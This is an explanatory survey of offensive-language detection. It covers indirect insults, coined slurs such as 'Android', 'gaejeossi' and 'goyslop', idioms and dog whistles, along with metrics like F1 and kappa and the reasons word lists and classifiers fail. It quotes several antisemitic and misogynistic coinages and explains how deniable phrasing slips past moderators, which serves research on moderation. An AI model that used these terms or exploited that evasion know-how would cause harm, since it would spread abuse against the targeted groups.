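# Indirect insults, coined slurs and culturally specific idioms in offensive-language detection

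## What counts as an indirect insult, and how detectors work

Offensive-language detection is the automatic sorting of text into offensive and harmless, usually so that a website can delete the offensive posts or pass them to a human moderator. Some offensive posts contain no offensive words, such as this sentence, translated from Chinese: "I don't want to talk to an Android person like you." A reader who knows Android only as Google's phone operating system would take it for an odd remark about gadgets. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *New Terms, New Toxicity* that Chinese social media bloggers turned "Apple" and "Android" into shorthand for high-end and low-end people. "Android" then lost its connection to phones and became a label for anyone the speaker considers poor, low in status or lacking in taste. To see the insult, a reader has to know that the two brands stand for classes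 of people, and which brand is the lower one.

People from outside a culture are bad at judging such remarks, but they improve once someone explains the reference. *LLM-C3MOD* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) asked three non-Koreans which of twelve Korean comments were offensive. They got 22% right. They could also answer "I don't know", so their score could fall below chance. The same people got 61% right when each comment came with a note on its cultural background. Twelve comments is very few, and seeing them a second time may have helped by itself, but the gain is large. Missing cultural knowledge also causes false alarms. In an earlier round, two participants marked a comment about rooting out "pro-Japanese collaborators" as offensive. Koreans did not, because the phrase refers to people who cooperated with Japan's colonial rule, a group that Korean society widely condemns.

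### Offensive language, hate speech and slurs

Researchers define offensive language in different ways, and the definition they choose determines what a detector learns to flag. *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019) gives the definition used in OffensEval, a research competition. Under that definition, a post is offensive if it contains profanity or a targeted offence, "which can be veiled or direct". This covers the Android sentence, but it also covers swearing aimed at nobody. Of the 4,640 offensive tweets in the paper's collection, 551 have no target, and one of the paper's examples is a person cursing a bad experience. Those tweets don't belong in the offensive class if a detector is meant only for insults.

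*Hidden behind the obvious* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2022) distinguishes offensive language from abuse, which requires intent. Offensiveness depends more on the words and how the receiver feels. The distinction is hard to apply in practice. In one large dataset the paper discusses, crowd workers used the labels "abusive" and "offensive" so similarly that the researchers merged them.

Hate speech is narrower, because it attacks people for who they are. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* defines it as any communication that attacks a person or group, or uses "pejorative or discriminatory language" about them, on the basis of religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent, gender or another identity factor. International human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech. The Android sentence could qualify under the UN definition, because it shows contempt for people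 with cheap phones and the UN page lists economic and social origin among the characteristics that can count. It would not qualify under a definition limited to race, gender and religion.

A slur is a word that demeans people for belonging to a group. A post that contains a slur is not necessarily offensive, since members of the targeted group may use the word among themselves without derogatory intent, which is called reclaimed use.

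### Explicit and implicit offence

*Understanding Abuse* (Waseem, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) compares the difference between explicit and implicit abuse to the linguistic distinction between denotation, a word's literal meaning, and connotation, the associations a culture attaches to it. *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) defines implicit hate speech as "coded or indirect language" that disparages a protected group or individual, or spreads harmful prejudice about them. Its examples are sarcasm, metaphor and circumlocution, which means talking around a thing instead of naming it. Explicit hate, by contrast, is direct and relies on specific keywords. Some indirect insults fall outside the definition of implicit hate speech. A sarcastic remark about a colleague's intelligence qualifies only if it also disparages him for a protected characteristic.

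Many researchers, including Yin and Zubiaga, decide whether an offensive post is explicit by checking it for slurs and swear words. Others go by meaning, which can give a different answer. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025) gives "You are worthless and don't deserve to be here" as an example of explicit abuse and "Someone of your background must find this task challenging" as an example of implicit abuse. Neither sentence contains a slur or a swear word, so the keyword rule would classify both as implicit.

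Published shares of implicit abuse therefore depend partly on the rule used to identify it. Yin and Zubiaga applied the keyword rule to AbuseEval, a relabelled version of the tweets that Zampieri and colleagues collected, and found no keyword in 2,163 of its 2,927 abusive posts, or 74%. In *ParsHate* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026), three native speakers judged 10,000 Persian tweets by meaning, and only 7% of the hateful ones were labelled implicit. Some of that gap must come from differences in language and in how the tweets were collected, but the different rules alone would make the two figures incomparable.

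### Indirect insults, coined slurs, idioms and respelling

The listener must infer an indirect insult, because no word in it is offensive by itself. Even a complete dictionary would not help with the sentence about "your background", for example, because every word has its ordinary sense and the contempt lies in what the speaker assumes.

One more dictionary entry would be enough to recognize a coined slur. The slur may be an ordinary word with a new derogatory sense, like "Android" or the Hindi word for "sweet", which *Hostility Detection Dataset in Hindi* (2020) records as a term of abuse for gay men. It may also be a new word. *Decoding Islamophobic Discourse* (2025) lists several that combine part of the word "Muslim" with a word for vermin or dirt. Cui and colleagues treat a new term as toxic only once its harmful meaning is established in common use, so a private joke between two friends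 does not qualify.

A culturally specific idiom is a fixed expression whose insulting sense depends on knowledge shared within a region, language or community. Bokaei and colleagues cite a Persian tweet that asks a group of clerics what colour of rope they would prefer. Iranian readers recognise the offer of a rope as a call for hanging. An outsider would miss the threat even if they knew each word or read a correct translation of the whole phrase.

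The kinds overlap. *Korean Online Hate Speech Dataset for Multilabel Classification* (2022) reports that people in South Korea insult others for their home region by mentioning its typical food, such as skate. This is an indirect insult because "skate" still means the fish and no fixed phrase is involved, but it also relies on local knowledge.

Replacing a letter in a known swear word with a symbol hides the word without making a new one. Software can often turn the symbol back into the letter, after which an ordinary word list works again. The Android sentence has no altered spelling to reverse. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction in its classification of coded language. It puts spelling changes in one class and has separate classes for existing words with a reassigned meaning, aliases that replace a name, and circumlocution, though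 one expression can belong to several classes. People also use these methods to talk about drugs or sex where a platform restricts those topics, so detecting coded language is not enough to detect offence.

### How a detector reaches its verdict

The simplest detector is a word list, also called a lexicon or keyword filter. Software compares the words in a post with the list and flags the post if any match. Yin and Zubiaga built a typical list by combining 1,532 slurs from Hatebase, a public database, with 298 swear words from No Swearing, a public website. A moderator can see immediately which entry caused a flag. But this method ignores the rest of the sentence, so an entry for "Android" would flag reviews of Android phones.

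A trained classifier learns from examples instead. It starts as a language model of modest size, such as Google's BERT, which has already picked up general patterns of word use from a large body of text. The developers then show it posts that people have labelled offensive or harmless. For each post the software does the following:

1. It cuts the text into words and pieces of words.
2. It turns each piece into a row of numbers that depends on the surrounding pieces.
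3. It combines these into a probability that the post is offensive.

During training, the software repeatedly compares that probability with the human label and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. ElSherief and colleagues trained BERT on 60% of their labelled tweets, used another 20% to choose settings such as the number of passes through the data, and kept the last 20% for the test. After training, the operator sets a threshold, often 0.5, and the detector flags any post that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more insults but also flags more harmless posts.

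A large language model needs no training for the particular task. The user writes an instruction in plain words, called a prompt, and the model generates an answer. *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026), a study of derogatory words in Bangla, uses a prompt that tells the model to act as an expert in Bangla language and culture. The prompt then gives a word and asks whether it would offend a Bangla speaker and how badly, on a scale from 1 to 5. Firoozfar and colleagues added four worked examples to their prompts and, in most of their trials, a description of the ways people code their meaning. Researchers call it zero-shot use when the prompt contains no examples and few-shot use when it contains some.

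The same model can serve as a prompted model or a trained classifier. Bokaei and colleagues first prompted Llama 3, whose weights Meta lets anyone download, and then trained it on their labelled tweets. After that, it belongs with the trained classifiers.

### Precision, recall and F1

Precision and recall measure how well a detector works. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are offensive, and recall is the share of offensive texts that the detector flags. If a word list flags 30 of 100 insulting posts along with 20 harmless ones, its precision is 30/50, or 60%, and its recall is 30/100, or 30%.

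F1 combines the two into one figure, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.30 / (0.60 + 0.30) = 0.40

The ordinary average would be 0.45. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two numbers, so a detector that finds few of the insults cannot get a good F1, even if its precision is very high.

These invented figures are close to real ones. AbuseEval contains 14,100 tweets, of which 4,640 are offensive or abusive. Yin and Zubiaga's combined list matches 2,054 of the tweets, and 1,471 of those matches are offensive or abusive. Used as a detector, the list would have a precision of 72%, a recall of 32% and an F1 of 0.44.

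Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, hides this kind of failure when insults are rare. If the 100 insulting posts in the first example were among 1,000 posts, the word list would classify 910 correctly, an accuracy of 91%, but a detector that never flags anything would reach 90%.

Many papers report macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the offensive and harmless classes. It is less misleading than accuracy, but a high score on the harmless class, which is easier, still raises it. In the example of 1,000 posts, the word list has an F1 of 0.95 on harmless posts and 0.40 on insulting ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.68. The best model that Zampieri and colleagues tested had a macro-F1 of 0.80 and still missed 37% of the offensive tweets. To find out how many insults get through, a reader needs the recall on the offensive class, and preferably the recall on indirect insults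 alone.

Macro-F1 is still useful for comparing detectors on the same test data. Llama 3 scored 0.50 on the Persian tweets when Bokaei and colleagues only prompted it, and 0.79 after they trained it.

### Kappa

All these scores take the human labels as the truth, so it matters how far the people who did the labelling, the annotators, agree with one another. The raw percentage of agreement flatters them, because two people who label at random will also agree some of the time. Kappa subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

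kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators label 100 posts, each marks 30 as insulting, and they agree on 80. If they had picked their 30 at random, both would mark a given post as insulting with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and as harmless with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Chance agreement is therefore 0.58, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Although the annotators agreed on 80% of all posts, they agreed on only 20 of the 40 that at least one of them marked as insulting.

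The correction matters most when insults are rare. If two annotators each mark 5 posts in 100, but never the same ones, they still agree on 90 posts, but kappa is slightly below zero.

The formula above is Cohen's kappa, which is for two annotators; Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more. Firoozfar and colleagues' two trained annotators, who had first practised on 150 other posts, reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.85 on whether a post contained coded language. In the Persian study, the three native speakers reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.69 on whether a tweet was hateful, but 0.43 for implicit hate that relied on a cultural or historical reference, mainly because they did not all recognise the same allusions.

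## How speakers coin slurs, hint at insults and draw on local knowledge

People usually build new insults from words that listeners already know. In 2024 the former head of a South Korean record label called male executives in her industry *gaejeossi*. Korea JoongAng Daily's *From 'oppa' to 'ajumma'* (2025) explains that the word joins *gae*, "dog", to *ajeossi*, "middle-aged man". A Korean hearing it for the first time could work it out, because "dog" is already an insult.

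Some word endings let speakers make many such compounds. In the film *The Matrix*, a red pill shows the hero the hidden truth about his world, and internet users now add "-pilled" to almost any word to describe someone who has adopted a worldview. Blue Square Alliance, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, has counted 7,800 mentions since January 2023 of "jew-pilled", which describes someone who has come to believe that Jews control the media, finance or politics. Extremists may use the term as praise, but it insults Jews by treating the conspiracy theory as a truth that someone has discovered.

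An ordinary word can also acquire a derogatory sense and keep its old one. *Agassi* was once a Korean honorific for the unmarried daughters of noble families, but it later came to include women who work in illegal adult entertainment. Korea JoongAng Daily retells a 2017 post in which a firefighter at the scene of a fire addressed a woman as *agassi*, meaning the old sense, and she asked furiously whether she looked like a prostitute to him. In other cases the two senses are unrelated, so readers can't infer the derogatory one from the ordinary one. For example, Waseem and colleagues recorded "Google" as a substitute for a slur against Black Americans.

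Speakers can also insult through metaphor, using existing words in their existing senses. *Somewhere along your pedigree, a bitch got over the wall!*, the title of a paper by Despot, Ostroški Anić and Veale (2023), is a metaphorical insult. "Pedigree" and "bitch" are both terms from dog breeding. Breeders shut in their pure-bred females to prevent chance matings, so a female that got over the wall would have had mongrel puppies. The listener has to apply this to their own family. A comparison makes that step explicit with "like" or "as", but may still leave the insult unstated. "He drives like my grandmother" is an insult only to listeners who know the stereotype about grandmothers' driving.

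An alias replaces the name of a person or group. Park and colleagues give the example of a Korean commenter who warned, under a news report of a mosque bombing, that readers would end up the same way "if Dori Dori gets elected". "Dori Dori" is a mocking nickname for Yoon Suk-yeol, the former president, who often moved his head from side to side in speeches. Readers need to know the nickname to tell whom the commenter is attacking, and they need the headline to understand "the same way".

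Speakers can also borrow a word from another language. *Goy* is the ordinary Hebrew and Yiddish word for a non-Jew. Users of the anonymous forum 4chan combined it with "slop" to make "goyslop". *Lexical laundering* (Benzoni, 2026) traces the term to a conspiracy theory that Jewish elites spread unhealthy processed food to weaken everyone else. People who don't know the word *goy* may take "goyslop" for harmless slang. Because the term refers to food, an annotator who considers only its literal meaning will miss that it attacks Jews.

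To understand an idiom, listeners have to know the whole phrase. A Chinese speaker who says that a man "wears a green hat" means that his wife is unfaithful. Much of the indirect hostility in a language can depend on such local knowledge. In the Persian tweets that Bokaei and colleagues collected, 48% of the implicit hate relied on a cultural or historical reference, and 36% relied on sarcasm or figurative language.

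### Two ways of classifying hidden meaning

Firoozfar and colleagues sort coded language into eleven classes, based on how a writer hides a meaning and how a reader recovers it, and divide these into 33 narrower mechanisms. They drafted the classes from six earlier classifications and linguistic theory, tested them on 300 posts, and added classes for whatever did not fit. They stopped when another 300 posts required no new class. The last column of the table shows how many of their 2,000 English posts from TikTok and Bluesky contained each class.

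| Class | What the reader does to recover the meaning | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| Orthographic transformation | Recognises a word despite altered letters or spacing | 151 |
| Phonetic substitution | Hears the intended word in one that sounds similar | 331 |
| Formal compression | Expands initials or a shortened word, such as "tism" for autism | 240 |
| Formal encoding systems | Reverses a fixed rule, such as a cipher | 63 |
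| Conventional sign reassignment | Recalls an agreed second meaning, such as "accountant" for sex worker | 128 |
| Morpho-lexical encoding | Takes a new word apart, such as "covidiot" | 56 |
| Referential alias encoding | Recognises a substitute name, such as "the bald billionaire" for Jeff Bezos | 29 |
| Semantic circumlocution | Infers the meaning from a euphemism, description or vague phrase | 135 |
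| Metaphorical and metonymic encoding | Follows a likeness or association, such as "snow" for cocaine | 45 |
| Pictorial and symbolic encoding | Reads an emoji as a picture, a symbol or a sound | 72 |
| Cross-linguistic transformation | Translates a word or converts it from another script | 10 |

The counts do not measure how common each class is on social media, because the researchers searched for posts with known coded terms. Of the 1,737 coded expressions in the posts, 257 used more than one mechanism. The two annotators still agreed fairly well on the class, with a kappa of 0.79.

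Most of the insults described above fit easily into one of the classes. *Gaejeossi* is morpho-lexical, *agassi* is a reassigned sign and "Dori Dori" is an alias. Idiom has no class of its own, so the green hat could count as a reassigned sign or as a metaphor. Sarcasm, a common way to insult people, fits none of the classes.

Despot and colleagues developed a typology and a working definition of implicit offence from a close reading of an implicitly offensive dataset. They also examined the part that figurative language and humour play in each type. They object that earlier typologies mix content with form. For example, the classification by ElSherief and colleagues has one class for language that portrays a group as inferior, which is a matter of content, and another for irony, which is a matter of form, so a sarcastic remark that a group is stupid belongs in both.

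Both classifications label form and content separately, but they differ on metaphor. Firoozfar and colleagues treat metaphor as a way of hiding meaning. Despot and colleagues complain that researchers treat it as the main device of implicit offence and ignore its equally important role in explicit offence. They have a point, since "You are a pig" is a metaphor but is openly insulting.

They also disagree about whether offence belongs in the scheme. Firoozfar and colleagues leave out the writer's purpose and the topic, so both "covidiot" and "passed away" for "died" count as coded language. That breadth helps a detector find coded text, and adding the eleven classes to a prompt improved the results of three large language models. The researchers suggest that a separate model or a human reviewer should then judge whether a post is harmful.

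Firoozfar and colleagues had their annotators mark the exact words that carry the hidden meaning. This is easy for an alias but much harder for a remark that is insulting only as a whole.

### Innuendo and deniability

*Rethinking Offensive Text Detection as a Multi-Hop Reasoning Problem* (2022) includes an indirect insult in its instructions to the people who wrote its examples. Someone mentions that they like horseback riding, and another person replies, "Oh, they are so strong!" The hidden insult is "You are very fat."

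The philosopher Paul Grice explained how listeners make this kind of leap in his essay "Logic and Conversation" (1975). People in a conversation normally expect each other to be truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as necessary. When a remark seems to fall short, the listener looks for a further meaning that would make it a sensible contribution. Grice called such a meaning an implicature. For the remark about riding, the reasoning could run as follows:

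1. "They" must refer to horses.
2. The strength of horses is an odd thing to bring up when someone mentions a hobby.
3. It would be relevant if this particular rider needed a strong horse.
4. A heavy rider needs a strong horse.
5. The speaker is therefore suggesting that the rider is fat.

Only the first step depends on the words, while the others rely on what the listener knows about horses and expects from conversation. A listener who stops at step 2 will only find the reply strange. Grice's best-known example is also an insult. A professor writes a reference for a student applying for a philosophy job, and says only that the student has excellent English and attended classes regularly. The reader concludes that the student is no good at philosophy, because the professor would otherwise have mentioned the student's ability.

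A speaker can cancel an implicature of this kind without contradicting what they said. The person who praised the horses could add, "I mean it, I've always admired them." Someone who said "You are very fat" could not take back the insult without contradicting themselves.

Steven Pinker, Martin Nowak and James Lee showed why this is useful in "The Logic of Indirect Speech" (2008). Their example is a driver who would like to bribe a police officer but doesn't know whether the officer is honest. Suppose the fine is $100, the bribe is $50, an arrest for bribery would cost the driver $1,000, and half of all officers are corrupt. The expected costs are:

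- saying nothing: $100
- offering a bribe openly: 0.5 × $50 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $525
- hinting at a bribe: 0.5 × $50 + 0.5 × $100 = $75

The hint works best because a corrupt officer will understand it and an honest one cannot prove anything. It loses this advantage if honest officers can arrest someone for hinting, or if corrupt ones miss the hint. A person who posts an insult in public is in a similar position, because friends will enjoy the hint while a moderator may find no rule that it breaks.

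Pinker and his colleagues add a reason for hinting that applies even when two people understand each other perfectly. After a plain insult, each knows that the other knows what happened, but after a hint the target can suspect an insult without being sure the speaker knows it was noticed. This lets both carry on as before.

In "Insinuation, Common Ground, and the Conversational Record" (2018), the philosopher Elisabeth Camp argues that speakers can still deny an insinuation even when nobody really doubts what they meant. They keep it off the record, which is the set of claims that others can hold them to. To object, the target has to spell out the missing steps. The rider would have to say, "You mean that I'm heavy," and the speaker could reply that the rider was the one who brought up weight. A denial is therefore poor evidence that a remark was innocent, and annotators who demand proof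 of intent will label many successful insinuations as harmless.

### Dog whistles

Anyone who thinks for a moment can decode the remark about horses, but a dog whistle has a second meaning that only an in-group recognises. ADL, a US organisation that monitors antisemitism, describes how the phrase "Jewish daycare" became more common as a dog whistle in 2025. The phrase could mean a nursery run by a synagogue, but some antisemites use it for any employer of women, because they believe that feminism is a Jewish invention that puts women in pointless jobs and keeps them from having children.

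The philosopher Jennifer Saul distinguishes two kinds of dog whistle in "Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language" (2018). With an overt dog whistle, the speaker wants the in-group to recognise the second meaning, as with "Jewish daycare". A covert one influences people who don't notice it. Saul's example is a 1988 US election advert about Willie Horton, a Black prisoner who committed violent crimes while on leave from prison. The advert did not mention race, but it made racial resentment matter more to how people voted. The effect faded once critics publicly called the advert racist. Exposure would not weaken an overt dog whistle like this, since its intended audience already knows the code.

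Robert Henderson and Elin McCready treat dog whistles as evidence about the speaker. In "How Dogwhistles Work" (2018) they model a listener who hears an expression and updates their estimate of what kind of person would choose it. In a simplified form, the calculation is Bayes' rule:

P(antisemite | phrase) = P(phrase | antisemite) × P(antisemite) / P(phrase)

Suppose a listener believes that 10% of the users on a site are antisemites, who write the phrase in 2% of their posts, and that everyone else writes it in 0.02%. After reading one post with the phrase, the listener's estimate of the probability that its author is an antisemite rises from 10% to 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.00018), or about 92%. Another listener, who reads the same post but assumes that both groups use the phrase equally often, stays at 10%. Henderson and McCready add that some dog whistles also change what the sentence means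 once the listener has recognised what kind of person is talking.

### What makes a new word a slur

A slur is harder to deny than a hint, because the contempt attaches to a particular word. Philosophers disagree about how a word comes to carry contempt, and their accounts lead to different conclusions about a word that is only a few months old.

Christopher Hom argues in "The Semantics of Racial Epithets" (2008) that contempt is part of a slur's meaning. A slur means something like "people who deserve bad treatment because of the bad qualities that come with belonging to this group". This meaning comes from the beliefs and practices of racist institutions, whatever an individual speaker has in mind. On this view, a new word for a group that already suffers discrimination should become a full slur as soon as it is tied to those beliefs, even if some speakers mean it kindly. It would have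 little derogatory content if the group had no such history.

Camp argues in "Slurring Perspectives" (2013) that a speaker who uses a slur signals allegiance to a derogatory way of thinking about the group. On this account, *gaejeossi* could derogate from its first use because its parts make that way of thinking obvious, while "Google" could do so only after listeners had learned the connection.

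Geoffrey Nunberg argues in "The Social Life of Slurs" (2018) that a slur means the same as the neutral word for the group. In his view, the contempt comes from the people known for using the slur, and a speaker who chooses their word over the neutral one takes their side. On this account, a coined word must have a recognisable community of users before it can be a slur. This fits Cui and colleagues' rule that a new term must be in established use before it counts as toxic.

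In "The Pragmatics of Slurs" (2017), Renée Jorgensen Bolinger also starts from the speaker's choice, arguing that someone who uses a slur when a neutral word is available signals that they share the attitudes people associate with it. The signal depends on the speaker knowing about that association, so a person who picks up "goyslop" from a cookery video and has never heard of the conspiracy theory would not send it. As the word's history becomes better known, a speaker's claim not to know it becomes harder to believe.

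Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore hold that slurs offend because using them is prohibited. Newly coined slurs are a problem for this view, since they can hurt people before anyone has thought of prohibiting them. Another objection, from *The semantic structure of Pejoratives*, is that a theory of insulting words should also work in reverse for words of praise, such as "saint", and a theory based on prohibition does not.

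Nunberg's and Bolinger's accounts seem the most useful for new words, because they allow the same word to be a slur from one speaker and ignorant slang from another. They also imply that an annotator needs to know who uses a word and what those speakers could have said instead. Hom's account would permit a simpler procedure, in which a word is either derogatory or not, but the person with the cookery video would then count as using antisemitic language.

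### "Kim yeosa"

"There goes Mrs Kim," a South Korean might say when a woman parks badly. Choi, in *The "Mrs. Kim" Cliché*, describes the Korean phrase, *Kim yeosa*, as a widely known way to demean women drivers, especially older ones. A listener has to know several things to understand it:

1. Kim is the most common Korean surname, so it can stand for anybody. The driver's name need not be Kim.
2. *Yeosa* is a respectful title for a married woman, and here the speaker doesn't mean the respect.
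3. Together, the surname and title refer to a stock character. Lee (2023), in *'Unnie Car' founder helps women break gender bias on roads*, describes her as a middle-aged housewife who has never worked outside the home.
4. This character drives badly, because the stereotype treats driving as a man's business.
5. Something has just gone wrong on the road, which is why the speaker mentions her.

A dictionary of names and titles would supply the first item and half of the second, but many Koreans learned the rest from pictures. According to Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet jokes, "Madam Kim" began in 2007 as a series of photographs of bizarre car accidents with captions about her blunders. People now also use the name for any reckless driver. Even when the driver is a man, the insult depends on the idea that women drive badly.

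The figures in the two articles give little support to the idea that women drive worse than men. Women caused 16.9% of car accidents in South Korea in 2013 and held 42% of driving licences in 2019. The years differ and women may drive fewer kilometres, so this does not prove that they drive better. Lee Yeon-ji, who runs car workshops for women, asked the newspaper whether anyone had ever heard of "Kim Chong-gak", a male counterpart. Her question implies that people treat bad driving as typical of women but not of men, which makes the phrase a slur and not just a name for bad drivers.

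Translation removes much of this. "Mrs Kim" sounds like a particular person, because Kim does not stand for everybody in English. "Madam Kim", the other common version, can suggest a brothel keeper. Neither shows how much respect *yeosa* expresses, so the sarcasm is lost. A Korean who wanted to be openly rude about a middle-aged woman could say *ajumma*, a word that has caused fights.

In Korean, using a plainer title for someone can be taken as an insult. Hwang, in *"Mrs. Kim Jung-sook and Ms. Kim Gun-hee" Kim Eo-jun's Honorific Remarks*, reports that a conservative group complained to South Korea's human rights commission about a radio host who called the wives of two former presidents *yeosa* but used the plainer *ssi* for the wife of President Yoon. The group considered this a deliberate insult. The English headline translates the titles as "Mrs." and "Ms.", which loses the insult because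 English speakers do not regard "Ms." as contemptuous.

The same report shows how a detector could raise a false alarm. Three recent presidents had wives with the surname Kim, so "Kim yeosa" in a political article may be a polite reference to one of them. A detector would have to use the surrounding text to distinguish this polite use from the insult for a bad driver.

The stereotype can also insult women without the phrase. Hyundai released an advert called "Lady Care" in which a young woman describes people like herself as "tasteful but clumsy in driving". Choi saw her as a younger, more glamorous Mrs Kim. Hyundai withdrew the advert in less than a week.

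### From a small forum to general use

"Kim yeosa" spread through discussion boards and became widely known. Benzoni's study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that tracks extremism, examines how antisemitic coinages spread the same way. In this process, which he calls lexical laundering, a term moves from an extremist forum into general use, where most people see nothing wrong with it, but the in-group still understands the original meaning.

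The study draws on about 305,000 antisemitic posts from more than 15 platforms and forums, collected between September 2025 and March 2026. The researchers searched for roughly 1,000 keywords. Only 30% to 50% of the matches were relevant, so they used a large language model to pick out the antisemitic ones. The model had an F1 score of 0.87 on hand-labelled posts.

Benzoni describes four stages and illustrates each with a different expression. Compounds that attach a homophobic slur to a word for Jews are still at the first stage. Nearly three-quarters of their uses were on 4chan, and only a few similar sites adopted them. Benzoni says this is because nobody could pass them off as innocent slang. As with bribes, wording that offers no deniability is risky to use in front of strangers.

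"Gorillion" is an invented number that mocks the count of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. Its use on forums stayed flat for years. When the war in Gaza began in October 2023, its use rose sharply on X but hardly changed on 4chan. An outside event can therefore revive an old term without much new activity on the forum where people coined it.

"Goyslop" spread further. Until the end of 2023 it appeared almost entirely on forums, but its use surged in late 2025, mainly on X and to a lesser extent on Reddit, YouTube and Bluesky. Health and wellness creators helped spread it. One used it in 37 videos within six months, and a single post drew 205,000 engagements. Conspiracy theorists still used it to accuse Jews of controlling the food supply, while others used it just to mean bad food, or applied it to reality television and gambling apps. James Fishback, a candidate for governor of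 Florida, got applause when he used it for school cafeteria food. When challenged, he first claimed ignorance and then said he had used it because it was funny.

The ending "-maxxing" comes from forums of "incels", men who blame women or their own looks for their lack of a sex life. There, "looksmaxxing" meant trying to become more attractive. The ending is now everyday slang for improving almost anything, and extremists have used this harmless form to coin new antisemitic compounds.

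These examples make the route plausible, but they don't show how often words take it. Benzoni compares four expressions that have reached different stages rather than following one through all four stages, and "-maxxing" was never antisemitic in itself. The evidence that overt slurs fail to spread comes mainly from one family of compounds.

The platform comparisons are also rough, as Benzoni acknowledges, because some sites let researchers collect far more data than others. In the raw data, 4chan accounts for 51% of the antisemitic abuse between users. Benzoni raises this to about 84% because the researchers had kept only a fifth of the 4chan posts. That figure comes from multiplying only the 4chan posts by five, but the researchers reduced several other large sources in the same way, so the true share is probably lower.

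It is less clear how slurs fall out of use. Firoozfar and colleagues note that users can replace a codeword once outsiders recognise it, and Benzoni expects the next coinage to be circulating by the time a platform flags "goyslop", though his study does not track any term to its replacement. Older examples show that such coinages are not new. *Digital Hate* describes how members of the American far right promoted "cuckservative" around 2016, and how antisemites on Twitter put triple parentheses around journalists' surnames to mark them as Jewish.

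Hostile slang can also acquire harmless uses. Chinese internet users developed Chouxiang, a playful mixture of similar-sounding characters, emojis and dialect, around 2015 to express negative feelings and avoid censorship. *Exploring the Capability Boundaries of LLMs in Mastering of Chinese Chouxiang Language* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a neutral code that young people now use for jokes, praise and everyday remarks as well as abuse. A detector that treated every Chouxiang post as hostile would therefore flag many harmless ones.

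## Why word lists and trained classifiers miss these insults

### Insults that are not on the list

A word list can flag only the expressions someone has added to it. In AbuseEval, the combined list that Yin and Zubiaga used matches 764 of the 2,927 abusive posts (26%) and 707 of the 1,713 posts that are offensive but not abusive (41%).

Most of the abuse that the list missed was explicit, so these figures do not mean that three-quarters of abuse is indirect. AbuseEval's original annotators marked 798 of the abusive posts as implicit and the other 2,129 as explicit. Parent, Georgiades and colleagues (2025) later relabelled the 798 implicit posts in *Annotating Hate Speech Towards Identity Groups*. The list matched at most 764 of the explicit posts, so at least 1,365 of its misses, or 63%, were open abuse in words that it lacked. "Pathetic" and "disgusting", which appear in Parent and colleagues'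 examples of abuse, are neither slurs nor swear words.

Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder (2021), in *Implicitly Abusive Language*, found the same problem with a different list. They read 500 abusive posts from each of five English datasets, all without a listed word. Of the sample from the tweets on which AbuseEval is based, 34% were openly abusive, compared with 8% to 11% in the other four datasets.

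A longer word list would catch more open abuse, but not "She still thinks she matters", one of Wiegand and colleagues' examples, because every word in it is ordinary. Moderators can add a coined slur to the list only after somebody has noticed it.

The measured recall of a list also depends on how researchers gathered the test posts. Yin and Zubiaga counted the same keywords in two other collections of tweets, which Davidson and colleagues published in 2017 and Founta and colleagues in 2018. Used as a detector of offensive or abusive posts, the list would score as follows:

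| Tweets | How the researchers found them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AbuseEval | Searches for phrases such as "you are" and "gun control" | 72% | 32% |
| Founta | A random sample, then a search within it for listed words and negative sentiment | 83% | 82% |
| Davidson | A search for words from Hatebase, plus other tweets by the same users | 84% | 99.8% |

The list matches 24,563 of the 24,783 Davidson tweets, including 96% of the harmless ones, because most of its entries come from Hatebase, the database that Davidson and colleagues used to search for tweets. Anyone who measured recall on this data would learn nothing about insults missing from the list.

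### Harmless uses of listed words

Of the 2,054 AbuseEval posts that contain a listed word, 583 (28%) are normal, so a word list flags them wrongly. People swear for emphasis, and some use reclaimed slurs among themselves. In the Davidson tweets, slurs about nationality and class are most common in harmless posts.

False alarms would be far more common on an ordinary social media feed. A third of the AbuseEval posts are offensive or abusive, while Yin and Zubiaga put the usual share on social media at less than 3%. The list flags 32% of the offensive posts and 6.2% of the normal ones. Among 10,000 posts, 300 of them offensive, it would flag about 95 offensive posts and 598 normal ones, for a precision of 95 / 693, or 14%. This estimate is rough because many of AbuseEval's normal tweets came from searches on heated political topics and may contain more swearing than everyday posts.

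A word list works best for words that have hardly any other use. Coined slurs such as "Android" and "Google" make the trade-off worse because their ordinary senses are so common.

Researchers still rely on word lists when they have too many posts to read. *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate* (2025), a study of 110 million messages on the social network Parler, counted a message as hate speech if it contained any of 1,598 terms. This rule is easy to apply and repeat, but it misses indirect insults that contain none of the terms and counts messages that quote a slur to object to it.

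### Lists that go out of date

Words can acquire insulting senses after a word list is compiled. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "gammon", a word for ham that became a political insult in Britain. A filter using an older list will miss the insult, and adding "gammon" to the list will make the filter flag recipes too.

A word-list entry can also outlive its coded meaning. Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023), in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, searched a century of speeches in the US Congress for racial dog whistles and recorded how conservative each speaker's votes were. In 1988, the year of the Willie Horton advert, the politicians who mentioned Horton were extremely conservative on average. Critics then called the advert racist, and the politicians who mentioned him were soon more liberal on average. A list that kept "Willie Horton"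 after 1988 would probably have later flagged the advert's critics.

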